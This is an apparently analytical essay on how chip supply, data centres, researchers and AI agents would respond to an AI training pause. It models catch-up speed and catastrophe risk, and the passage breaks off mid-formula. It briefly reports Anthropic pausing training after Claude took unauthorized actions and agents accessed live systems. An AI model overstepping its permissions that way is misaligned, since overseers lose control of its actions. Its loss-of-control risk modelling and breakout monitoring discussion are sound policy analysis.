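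The owner's finances would affect what it did with unused chips. One aerospace company with plenty of cash spent four months selling privately before it held an auction, and 32% of its sales went to other aerospace firms. A heavily indebted company went straight to auction, where aerospace firms made only 4.6% of the purchases. In a pause, indebted neoclouds would similarly be more likely to sell quickly and cheaply, while Google or Microsoft could afford to wait.

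Owners may also keep equipment because resale prices are low. In an earlier slump, one of the aerospace plants ran at very low output for almost ten years, but its owner did not sell the machines. Ramey and Shapiro think this may have been sensible because selling would have meant a large loss.

### What remains of a data centre

The parts of a data centre age at very different speeds. The table combines the lifetimes used at Jean Zay with those in companies' accounts and practice.

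| Part | Expected life | After a two- or three-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 25 years | Nearly as useful as before |
| Building | 10 to 25 years | Nearly as useful as before |
| Cooling | 20 years | Works, but may not suit newer chips |
| Fibre links between sites | Decades | Nearly as useful as before |
| Data storage | About 9 years | Works, but is ageing |
| Servers, AI chips and network switches | 5 to 6 years in most accounts, often longer in use | Most still work, but have lost a third or more of their value |

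How long a building stays in use is partly a business decision. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lengthened the accounting life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25, citing its experience of operating them. The article gives a typical life of 10 to 15 years. A building may also outlast its lease. American data-centre leases traditionally ran for 10 to 15 years, but *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, finds that AI tenants increasingly want shorter terms that match the life of their computers. If such a lease ended during a pause, the landlord might rent the site, with its power supply, to a customer outside AI.

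Keeping data centre sites available would shorten catch-up considerably, because building a very large data centre takes years, while fitting new machines into an existing one takes months. Some older sites would need stronger cooling and more power for each rack before they could hold the latest chips. A developer that had kept its sites through the pause could run its old chips there immediately and replace them as new ones arrived, so its progress would depend mainly on how many chips the factories supplied.

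## Whether researchers and engineers leave, and whether they return

An owner can switch chips off for a year and find them in the same racks afterwards. Employees need a salary and something worthwhile to do in the meantime, or they will look for other jobs. How soon a laboratory could return to its old pace after a pause therefore depends partly on what its staff had done during it. They might:

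- stay and do work that the pause permits;
- move to safety research or products, usually with the same employer;
- leave AI for another field;
- never enter it, in the case of students and others who would have joined.

Within weeks of a restart, a laboratory could reassign people still on its payroll. It would have to persuade former employees to come back, and it might wait years for students who had chosen another subject.

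### Staff moves in 2026

The company pauses of 2026 were the easiest case, because the interruptions were short and the employers kept paying their staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. This shows that a laboratory can redirect a large group of people, but the pauses did not cause the transfer. The moves began in April, according to Fortune, before that summer's pauses, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes them as temporary and part of an earlier companywide security push. The engineers also came from products, not from research that the company had stopped.

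Anthropic's delay of pretraining in November is a better test. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, so some would otherwise have worked on the next model. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical team leaders.

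Much of the new work is similar to the old work. Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make its models better aligned, and it checks whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. People who spend a few months on this will probably be at least as prepared for the next training run as they were before.

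These employees also knew roughly when training would resume. The company planned to review the delay in January and extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. An open-ended pause would be harder on a company that paused alone. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Researchers who wanted to work on the most capable models would then have good reason to join a competitor.

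If every laboratory stopped, researchers would have no competitor to join, but far more of them would need other work. One company can find useful safety and security jobs for a few hundred employees, but nobody has tried to find years of such work for most of the field at once.

### What a gap in funding does to research staff

The best evidence on longer-lasting career effects comes from American biomedical laboratories. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied delays in renewing the R01, the most common research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 usually lasts four or five years, and the head of the laboratory then applies to renew it. Even a successful renewal can arrive late, for example because Congress has not passed a budget or because reviewers rejected the first application. Among grants renewed between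 2005 and 2018, about a fifth had a funding gap of 30 days or more, and the median of those gaps was 88 days.

Tham and colleagues linked payroll data from 33 research universities to tax records, the census and lists of publications. They compared people whose laboratory had a funding gap with people whose laboratory renewed a grant in the same year without a gap. The two groups' careers had followed similar paths before the grants expired, which makes it more likely that the gap caused the later differences.

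In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the probability that a staff member had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points. The increase appeared immediately and lasted for at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). Faculty, who often have permanent contracts, showed no measurable effect.

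| Measure, laboratories with one grant | Effect of a funding gap |
|---|---|
| No job in the United States, all staff | Up 3.0 points |
| No job in the United States, students and postdocs | Up 6.1 points |
| No American job and absent from the 2020 census | Up 1.6 points |
| No American job and no publications that year | Up 2.6 points |
| Earnings of people who kept working in the United States | Down about 20% |

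Most of the people lost this way did not return to research within five years. About half had left the country, and few continued to publish. A laboratory head told the researchers about a technician who had to look for another job because of the uncertainty and had already started one when the money arrived.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues infer that universities and laboratory heads cannot cover even a brief gap. During a gap, recipients usually do not know whether the grant will be renewed, and one union contract required the university to warn staff six months ahead if it had not secured their funding. An AI pause, however long it eventually lasted, could have a similar effect in its first months if employees did not know whether their jobs would survive.

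The study also covered about 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several R01s. A gap in one grant had no detectable effect on their employment, because their laboratory heads could pay them from another. An AI company with large revenue from existing models is in much the same position during a research halt. A young company that depends on investors to fund its first large model is closer to a laboratory with one grant, and would probably lose people sooner.

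Visas affected who left, because foreign researchers who need one cannot easily stay in the country without a job, and universities can offer visas that private employers cannot. After a gap, American-born staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to have no American job, while the increase for people born abroad was 1.8 points and statistically insignificant. But nearly all the foreign-born staff who no longer had an American job left the country. If only the United States paused AI research, some foreign researchers might therefore continue it elsewhere, and the field would keep their skills even though American laboratories lost them.

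The effect of the gaps was small beside ordinary turnover. Even in laboratories without a gap, the share of staff working at an American university fell from about 90% when the grant expired to about 60% five years later. Many of the staff were students and postdocs in temporary positions. A gap lowered university employment by 5 percentage points in the first year, but the difference had disappeared after two years, so the gaps had mostly brought forward departures that would have happened anyway.

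AI laboratories have fewer temporary staff, but people leave them too. A laboratory that stopped recruiting during a long pause could shrink considerably even if the pause caused few resignations. One that still had reason to hire would shrink less.

### When a government restricts one kind of research

Unlike a funding gap, which interrupts everything a laboratory does, a research halt would forbid only particular work. American policy on stem cells was also selective. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists could still do the restricted work with private money, but they had to raise it and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies.

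In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute describes his response to the restrictions as "limiting my effort in this field", because the extra work was taking time and resources from his other projects. He stayed in the field but was doing less of the restricted research than he wanted to.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how much research the policy prevented. They took important stem-cell papers published before the restriction and counted how often later papers from each country cited them. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy did not affect. A fall in American citations to the stem-cell papers, relative to both foreign citations and citations to the RNA interference papers, would suggest that the policy was the cause.

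Furman and colleagues estimate that American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007, while the funding restriction was still in force. The recovery was nearly complete at elite universities, which Furman and colleagues think had found other ways to pay for the work. The number of papers written with foreign partners also fell less than the number of purely American ones.

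In the stem-cell case, scientists found ways around a restriction. The case is weaker evidence about whether they return after one, and because the study counts papers, its data don't show whether the same people resumed work or newcomers replaced them. Both workarounds depended on the policy covering only federal money in one country. Under a national halt, American AI researchers could likewise work with partners abroad, unless the law forbade it. A worldwide research halt would rule that out and forbid the work regardless of who paid for it, so research would be much less likely to recover during the halt.

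The American pause on "gain-of-function" research looks more like an AI research halt, but it is a weak guide to what people would do if a government forbade most of their work. In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such work. The pause affected only about 20 projects, some of which later received exemptions, and virologists had plenty of other research to do.

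### Students and other recruits

The effect on recruitment depends on what people outside the field expect. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering enrolment in the United States is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. A model in which students try to forecast future demand for engineers fit the data reasonably well. If students do look ahead in this way, announcing a ten-year halt could reduce applications to AI courses before any researcher lost a job.

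The number of new engineers can rise greatly when employers offer higher pay. In the early 2000s, many American petroleum engineers were retiring just as oil prices and exploration rose, and employers offered much higher starting salaries. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* reports that the number of petroleum engineering graduates quadrupled between 2003 and 2013. Nearly all of the additional graduates were American students.

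But students respond slowly, because a degree takes years. Kuehn and Salzman describe how this delay produces "cobweb" cycles in engineering. A shortage raises pay, which attracts students, but by the time they graduate, employers may no longer need so many. Pay then falls and fewer students enrol, which leads to the next shortage.

American computing went through a similar cycle after the dot-com crash. The number of bachelor's degrees awarded in computing each year kept rising until about 2004, because most students already enrolled finished their degrees. By 2009 it had fallen by more than a third, and it did not regain its peak until about 2015.

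On that timetable, a three-year AI pause would barely reduce the number of people qualifying during it. The smaller classes would graduate afterwards, when laboratories wanted to expand again. A pause of seven or eight years would reduce the number more, because almost everyone who qualified in its last years would have chosen their subject after it began. Students might ignore a short pause with a fixed end date, since they would graduate after it ended.

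When a pause ended, AI laboratories could also recruit mathematicians, physicists and software engineers. These people would need some time to learn the work, but much less than a new student would. During the computing boom of the 1990s, employers hired skilled immigrants and workers from other occupations as well as new graduates, according to the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018). If companies went on building products with existing models during a pause, demand for people with computing skills would not necessarily fall as it did after 2001.

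### How long skills last

Someone who returns after several years may find that the field has changed. France's technology boom gives some idea of how quickly technical skills lose value. Hombert and Matray (2021), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, followed skilled people who entered the labour market in the late 1990s, a third of whom joined the information and communication technology sector. Those who joined it started on pay 5% higher than similar entrants to other sectors, but fifteen years later they earned 6% less.

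In the latest version of their paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), Hombert and Matray attribute the reversal to skills that became obsolete unusually fast. They reject the explanations that it came from job losses, from weak demand for the sector's services, or from the boom attracting less able workers. During the boom, investors put a disproportionate amount of money into the companies whose workers later lost the most productivity.

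These workers lost ground while they were employed, so the study measures how quickly technical knowledge becomes outdated, not how an absence affects it. The consequences of leaving for an AI researcher would depend on the scope of the pause. Under a training cap, colleagues would keep developing new methods on small runs, and someone who came back after three years would have a lot to learn. A research halt would probably drive more people away, but those who returned could catch up more easily because methods would have changed little.

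A group can also lose an ability that none of its members had alone. Economists call this organisational forgetting. The best-known case is Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, whose production rose and fell sharply during the 1970s. The economist Lanier Benkard estimated that the company lost almost 40% of its accumulated production experience each year. If an AI laboratory forgot at that rate, a team that had trained the largest models would have little of its advantage left after a three-year pause, even if all its former members had found good jobs.

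Other researchers think this estimate is far too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski of costs before and after strikes at the aircraft makers Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had stayed at work during the strikes, so the companies still knew how to build the planes even if individual workers had lost some practice.

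Kleiner and his co-authors then built a model of production that also counted shortages of parts, strikes, and finished aircraft grounded for maintenance. Airlines sometimes delayed production by asking for parts from unfinished planes to repair the grounded ones. Once the model included these disruptions, it explained most of what earlier work had attributed to forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on MD-80 costs as company economists, so they knew of problems that did not appear in ordinary production data. For Lockheed, they lacked figures on parts shortages and used an indirect measure, which makes their reply to Benkard somewhat weaker.

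Strikers usually expect to return to the same job, and their managers never left. In that respect, a strike is much more like Anthropic's six-week delay than a research halt lasting years, when managers might leave too.

Organizations can lose knowledge when staff leave or when the skills of those who stay fade. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, a study of ambulance companies, sets out to separate the two effects. The difference matters because a laboratory could limit turnover by paying people to stay, but that would not give them practice at running very large training jobs. Large clusters that serve customers would provide some practice even during a research halt, since engineers there also have to deal with faulty chips and networks. A training cap would also allow some practice on smaller runs.

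### What AI researchers could earn elsewhere

The largest difference between AI researchers and most of the people in these studies, such as postdocs whose grants are late, is that AI researchers can earn far more elsewhere. In 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Quartz's *Meta said to be pausing its very expensive AI hiring spree*. Meta hired more than 50 specialists in a few months and then froze most hiring in its AI unit.

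Offers on that scale exist because companies are competing to build better models. If only one company paused, its researchers could still get such offers, so it might quickly lose its best people. If all companies had to halt research, employers would have little reason to pay so much. Researchers could still find well-paid jobs in software, finance or other sciences, but a profitable AI company could afford to match those salaries. A universal halt would therefore make researchers easier to keep, although companies would also have less reason to keep them.

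Shares that employees have been promised but not yet received can keep a team together for a year or two, as long as the shares remain valuable. Several members of a Meta AI team left around the date in August when they received theirs. A long halt could reduce the shares' value, and researchers who were already rich could afford to stop working or wait for AI research to resume.

The table sets the cases beside a long research halt.

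| Case | Length | Expected restart | Other work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late NIH grants | Usually a few months | Uncertain | Other universities, industry, jobs abroad | 3 points more without an American job |
| Stem-cell restrictions from 2001 | Several years | No date | Private funding, foreign partners, other biology | Output 35–40% below expectation, then recovery |
| Computing after 2001 | Several years of weak demand | Uncertain | Other subjects and occupations | More than a third fewer degrees by 2009 |
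| Aircraft strikes | Short | Expected | Temporary work at most | Costs rose slightly and soon recovered |
| Anthropic's delay in 2026 | At least six weeks | January, unless extended | Safety and security in the same company | Dozens moved, with more than 100 to follow |
| Research halt for several years | Years | Depends on the agreement | Products, safety, other industries | Unknown |

Nobody has observed a long halt in which employers were rich enough to keep paying their researchers. Evidence from the laboratories with several grants suggests that money prevents most early departures. Money would work less well later, because researchers who care mainly about building more capable systems may not want to spend five years on something else, however well it pays.

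Governments could influence how many researchers and engineers leave and how many return. If they funded a large safety research programme during the halt, more people would stay close to the field, and laboratories could rehire them quickly when the halt ended. But the programme would also preserve much of the expertise that developers need to catch up.

### AI agents as research staff

All of this evidence concerns people, but AI laboratories also use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little help. Laboratories do not lose agents to resignations or career changes. If agents do a large part of the research, a laboratory could lose much of its human staff during a pause and still be able to resume quickly.

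AI agents' share of research work appears to be growing fast, judging by the laboratories' own reports. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

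OpenAI also relied on its own measurements, and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. On these figures, agents still depended heavily on human researchers in 2026, and a laboratory that had lost most of its people could not simply have carried on.

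To restart its agents after a pause, a laboratory would need the stored model, the software around it and enough chips. The model would be as capable as it was when the pause began, and the laboratory could reassign chips that were serving customers. It could therefore have agents working again long before it could recruit and train new staff.

Agents also link chips and labour, which people in the overhang debate usually treat separately. If installed compute had tripled during a pause, a laboratory with an unchanged share of it could run about three times as many copies of the same agent. A growing stock of chips would then add to the research workforce as well as to the size of training runs. If the stock had shrunk, the laboratory would have to run fewer agents or take compute from other uses.

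More AI agents would speed up research only if they could do the work that was holding it up. Suppose a senior researcher chooses the experiments and agents carry them out. Doubling the number of agents then helps only while good experiments are waiting to be run. If the senior researcher has left, the agents may run many experiments of little value. The people who choose the experiments would therefore be the hardest to replace, and they might also have the most money and the best offers elsewhere.

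Junior staff matter less to a restart if AI agents can do their work. A fall in the number of new graduates, which might otherwise slow a laboratory for years after a pause, would then do little harm at first. It could do more harm later, because senior researchers start as junior ones.

The effect on AI agents would also depend on the scope of the pause. Under a training cap, agents could keep doing research, in growing numbers if companies kept buying chips, contrary to the view that every input would slow down. A research halt would have to cover agents as well as people, or a company could send its researchers home and let the agents continue. Inspectors might find agents easier to control than people, who can think about algorithms without a computer. The AI Futures Project's rule that all computing must serve outside customers would stop a company's own agents from doing research, provided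 inspectors could tell whether customers were using their agents for the same research.

Governments might still allow AI agents to do safety research during a halt. Anthropic reported encouraging results from an experiment in which Claude developed methods for correcting alignment failures in AI models. The company noted that the failures were narrower than those in the models it sells, and that it rejected a method only if the method damaged a small set of abilities chosen in advance. It also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

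A laboratory that used AI agents for safety research throughout a pause would keep its tools working and its staff practised at supervising the agents. To resume capabilities research, it would mainly have to give the agents different tasks.

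## How chip and labour responses change the catch-up

The responses of chipmakers and research staff are hard to compare because one is measured in chips and the other in careers, but a model of AI progress can convert both into months. The economist Li Gan published two papers in autumn 2026 that use such a model, and both assume that compute keeps growing at its usual rate during a pause. Their results therefore apply if the overhang argument is right about chips, and a small change to the model gives the results if it is wrong.

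### A pause while compute keeps growing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes an AI developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project judges that, without a pause, going from 0 to 1 would take 18 months and carry a 75% probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

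In the model, compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so a developer needs four times as much compute to work twice as fast. Research capacity, the rate of progress possible with a given amount of compute and an AI model of given capability, therefore doubles every 12 months. Better AI models also speed up research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning.

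Keeping a model of a given capability in use adds "state hazard" every month. Training a stronger model adds "step hazard", which depends on how much capability rises, not how long the rise takes. At normal speed, each contributes half of the total hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

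If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month research halt at the start adds 0.028 to *H* because the existing model stays in use for another year. But the developer restarts with four times as much compute and passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels, which lowers *H* by 0.201. Overall, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%.

A later halt keeps a more dangerous model in use while everyone waits. If the halt begins after month 12.8, this added danger outweighs the benefit of halting, and the probability rises. In a slower version, where the whole period takes 36 months, a halt at the start lowers the probability by only 2.3 points, but halts still lower it if they begin before month 30.

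In this case the overhang makes the pause safer, contrary to the usual argument. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also considers a government that slows research by limiting it to 7.7% of compute. If safety research still achieves nothing, the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers spend longer at every level and never move faster than they would have without it.

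### Why growing compute shortens a mutual pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same growth to an agreement between two countries. Both stop capability research while the leader is six months ahead, and either could secretly start again. Much of the follower's early progress comes from learning the leader's methods, which helps less as the gap narrows, so at the start of the pause it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still.

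The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the time needed to close it shrinks as more compute becomes available. A secret programme that began after 12 months would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after 24 months would need only 5.7. Inspectors would have less time to discover a programme that started later, so the countries would have to pay for more intensive monitoring.

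In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and an undetected breakout 3.2. A breakout stops being attractive once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as the pause. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The necessary monitoring costs more than that once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement no longer has both countries' support.

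That date is only an illustration, since Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If growing compute shortened that time too, the agreement might last only until month 12.4. A verified commitment by both countries to equal safety research would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

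Both papers list their assumption of steady compute growth among their limitations. Gan acknowledges that a pause can change the incentive to invest in chips. That would change the catch-up time, but neither paper calculates by how much. The calculations below extend the model to do so, and their results are not Gan's.

### A formula for catch-up

The formula accounts for chips through the continuation share *b*, the fraction of the usual growth rate of installed compute that persists during the pause. It is 1 if growth is unaffected, 0 if the stock of compute stays flat, and negative if the stock shrinks. Because research capacity depends on compute, a pause that halves the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of research capacity.

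The variable *r* is the share of research effectiveness that a laboratory retains after staff leave or fall out of practice. If these losses slow the laboratory to four-fifths of the speed its compute would once have allowed, *r* is 0.8.

Let *g* be the normal monthly growth rate of research capacity, and let capacity equal 1 when the pause begins. Consider a milestone that developers would have reached *u* months later without a pause. Over those months their capacity would have added up to

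(e<sup>*gu*</sup> − 1) / *g*

This total is the amount of work the milestone requires. After a pause of *d* months, capacity restarts at *r*e<sup>*bgd*</sup>. If normal growth then resumes at once, capacity over the next *v* months adds up to

*r*e<sup>*bgd*</sup>(e<sup>*gv*</sup> − 1) / *g*

The milestone requires the same amount of work either way, because developers restart from the same capability. Setting the two totals equal gives

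e<sup>*gv*</sup> = 1 + (e<sup>*gu*</sup> − 1)e<sup>−*bgd*</sup> / *r*

When *b* and *r* are both 1, this formula matches the one Gan uses for a secret programme in one of two equally advanced countries. The table applies it to a two-year pause and a milestone that was 12 months away when the pause began.

| Continuation share | Compute at restart, as a multiple of the stock at the start | Months to the milestone, *r* = 1 | Months to the milestone, *r* = 0.8 | Total delay, *r* = 1 |
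|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 15.9 months |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 19.0 months |
| 0 | 1 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 months |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 27.3 months |

If compute grows at its usual rate during the pause, developers afterwards do a year's work in just under four months, about three times as fast as without a pause. If it grows at half that rate, the catch-up is much weaker. If the stock of compute stays flat and staff are as effective as before, there is no catch-up. If the stock halves, progress is slower than before the pause.

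Even with the strongest catch-up, developers reach the milestone almost 16 months late, in month 28 instead of month 12, because they do no work towards it for the first 24 months. They recover more of the lost time before later milestones. With *b* and *r* at 1, a milestone originally two years away arrives about 10 months late, and one three years away about 5 months late.

For distant milestones, the 1 in the formula has little effect. If *r* is 1, *v* approaches *u* − *bd*, so the final delay approaches (1 − *b*)*d*. For a two-year pause, that delay approaches zero if *b* is 1, one year if *b* is 0.5 and two years if *b* is 0. The two simplified models that AI Impacts contrasted are the cases where *b* is 1 and 0.

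### Chips compared with staff

In the formula, a loss of staff has the same effect as a loss of growth. Working at 80% effectiveness is equivalent to losing 3.9 months of growth in research capacity or, in a two-year pause, to lowering the continuation share by 0.16.

The loss of staff and skills would have to reduce research effectiveness by three-quarters to have as much effect as two years without growth in chips. A loss that large is unlikely if employers keep paying their researchers, and AI agents could do some of the work of those who leave. Chips are therefore likely to matter more than staff after a pause of two years or longer. After a pause of a few months, staff could matter more, because little compute would have accumulated, while even short funding gaps have led some researchers to leave their field.

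The earlier estimates of chip demand show which continuation shares are plausible. If uses other than research grew at their recent rate over a two-year research halt, *b* would be about 0.87 and the milestone would take about 4.5 months. If those uses doubled each year, *b* would be about 0.45 and the milestone would take about 7.4 months. If they stopped growing, *b* would be 0 and the milestone would take about 12 months. If governments limited chip output to its level in the year before the halt, *b* would be about 0.37 and the milestone would take about eight months.

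A 27% fall in chip demand therefore lengthens the catch-up by less than a month if everyone else keeps buying. Reducing *b* to −0.25 in two years would require half of the installed compute to disappear. Chip failures would remove far less than that, so governments or owners would have to take working chips out of use.

How much developers gain from extra compute is also uncertain, and the square-root rule is an assumption about it. Developers with a continuation share of 1 would reach the milestone in about 1.5 months if research speed rose in proportion to compute, but would need about 6.5 months if sixteen times as much compute only doubled their speed.

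The assumed growth rate of compute matters less. Using the measured 3.3-fold annual growth instead of Gan's fourfold would raise *v* from 3.9 to 4.4 months.

The length of the pause affects the result more. If compute grows as usual, developers need 7.0 months to do a year's work after a one-year pause and 2.0 months after a three-year pause. At half the usual growth, they need 9.3 and 5.2 months respectively. If the compute stock stays flat and no skills are lost, they need 12 months however long the pause lasts.

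### Slow recovery and research during the pause

The formula assumes that compute returns to its usual growth as soon as the pause ends, but chipmakers that had stopped expanding might need about two years to upgrade their factories. The table shows what happens if compute keeps growing at its slower rate for two years after the pause.

It also covers the case where some work towards the milestone continues during the pause, as it would under a training cap and might, illegally, under a research halt. If a tenth of the usual research continues for 24 months, the work done by restart equals a tenth of the total capacity available during the pause.

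| Two-year pause, *r* = 1 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth resumes at once | 3.9 months | 7.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Growth stays slow for two more years | 3.9 months | 7.7 months | 17.3 months |
| A tenth of research continues during the pause | 2.8 months | 5.8 months | 10.8 months |
| A quarter continues | 1.0 month | 3.9 months | 8.7 months |
| Half continues | 0 | 0 | 4.6 months |

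A slow recovery makes little difference if chip growth only halved, but a large difference if it stopped. If growth stopped, a slow recovery also doubles the final delay, from two years to four, because developers lose two more years of growth. The catch-up could be faster if governments or companies rushed to rebuild. If a flat stock began to grow eightfold a year at the restart instead of fourfold, developers would reach the milestone in 10.6 months instead of 12.

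Research that continues during the pause has a stronger effect. A zero in the table means developers have already done all the work and need only train the model. With normal chip growth and half of research continuing, developers would have made about 16 months of ordinary progress by the end of the pause. This is close to the sudden jump that the overhang argument predicts, and it can happen more easily after a training cap than after a research halt.

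These figures probably overstate what researchers could achieve under a cap. They assume that small experiments can replace large ones, and that researchers benefit from the better models they would have trained without a cap, when they would have to keep using the old ones. The fractions also measure useful progress, not the share of chips or staff still at work. A cap might stop only an eighth of R&D spending and still prevent a much larger share of progress.

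More chips also let developers do more research during a cap. If half of research continues but the chip stock stays flat, the milestone is still 4.6 months away at the restart. A limit on chips would therefore slow progress both during a training cap and after it.

### What slower chip growth does to Gan's results

The continuation share determines whether the 12-month halt in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lowers risk when safety research achieves nothing. With compute growing as usual, the halt lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points. Repeating the calculation with half the usual growth reduces this to about 1.9 points, and halts stop being useful after about month 10.5 instead of 12.8.

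If compute does not grow, developers cross the later levels no faster than before, so nothing offsets the extra year with the existing model. The halt raises the probability by about 0.7 points, and the break-even continuation share is about 0.14. In this special case, governments that limited chips to prevent an overhang would make the pause slightly more dangerous.

Slower growth has the opposite effect on a mutual pause, because secret programmes also get less compute. In Gan's main example, support for the agreement ends once research capacity has grown about threefold, at month 18.9. At half the usual growth, capacity would reach that level at about month 38, after the planned 36-month pause had ended. If the stock stayed flat, the time to respond would not shrink.

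In Plan A, the pause lasts five years and the stock of chips grows between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. Twofold growth is half of Gan's rate, so with the other values in the example unchanged, the agreement would lose support some time after month 38, before the planned restart. With 1.3-fold growth, it could last the full five years. Cheaper inspections would extend it in either case.

Two countries with equal capability have less time to respond. Suppose a breakout succeeds once a secret programme has made as much progress as developers would normally make in the first 12 months. An agreement between the two countries would then last until month 12.4 with normal chip growth, or until about month 28 with half that growth.

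### When faster catch-up is more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how the speed of technological progress in general affects risk. If each level of technology carries a certain risk per year, faster progress reduces the total risk because civilisation spends less time at each level. This result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. They note that delaying tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may well be safer than speeding up or slowing down both.

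In one theoretical model, protection improves at a fixed rate over time. If dangerous technology advances slowly enough, the total risk stays finite and civilisation may survive. If the technology speeds up while protection does not, catastrophe can become certain. Catch-up after an AI pause could create the same imbalance, because a larger stock of chips would speed up capability research but would not necessarily help governments write rules or safety researchers understand new AI models.

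In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgments that each month of safety research at its usual share of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger. At that rate, a 12-month halt that moves researchers' compute to safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 20%. If developers return to their original pace after the halt rather than speeding up, the probability falls to about 15%, because safety researchers have more time before each new level. A flat stock of chips would have the same effect, since developers would have no extra compute to speed them up.

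| Probability of catastrophe | No halt | 12-month halt, compute grows as usual | 12-month halt, compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research achieves nothing | 75% | 70% | 76% |
| Safety research is as productive as Gan infers | 75% | 20% | 15% |

Fast catch-up therefore does harm when safety research works, though it helps when the research is useless. But productive safety research also makes the halt far more valuable overall. The overhang takes away five of the 60 points the halt could have saved, so on these figures it is a reason to slow the restart but not to avoid the halt.

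The calculations so far assume that moving twice as fast doubles the danger per month from training stronger models. Developers then face this danger for half as long, so the total stays the same. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, speed does not change this part of the risk if each experiment is equally dangerous no matter how many others happen at the same time.

Speed adds to the total risk if the monthly danger rises more than proportionally with speed (a strictly convex relationship). This condition appears in a passage from a later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). For example, if running twice as many experiments at once quadruples the monthly danger, finishing them in half the time doubles the total danger. This might happen in AI if developers had too little time to examine one model before training the next, or if several laboratories had accidents at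 once and governments could not respond to all of them.

Even then, moving as slowly as possible would not be safest, because dangerous models would stay in use for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That conclusion is about technology as a whole, so it does not establish how fast AI developers should move after a pause.

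A rough calculation shows how steep the relationship must be for catch-up to add danger. Suppose developers move *s* times as fast as normal, and monthly step hazard is proportional to *s*<sup>*α*</sup>. They spend 1/*s* as long at each level, so state hazard changes by a factor of 1/*s* and step hazard by *s*<sup>*α*−1</sup>. If the two are equal at normal speed, total danger on the way to the milestone changes by a factor of

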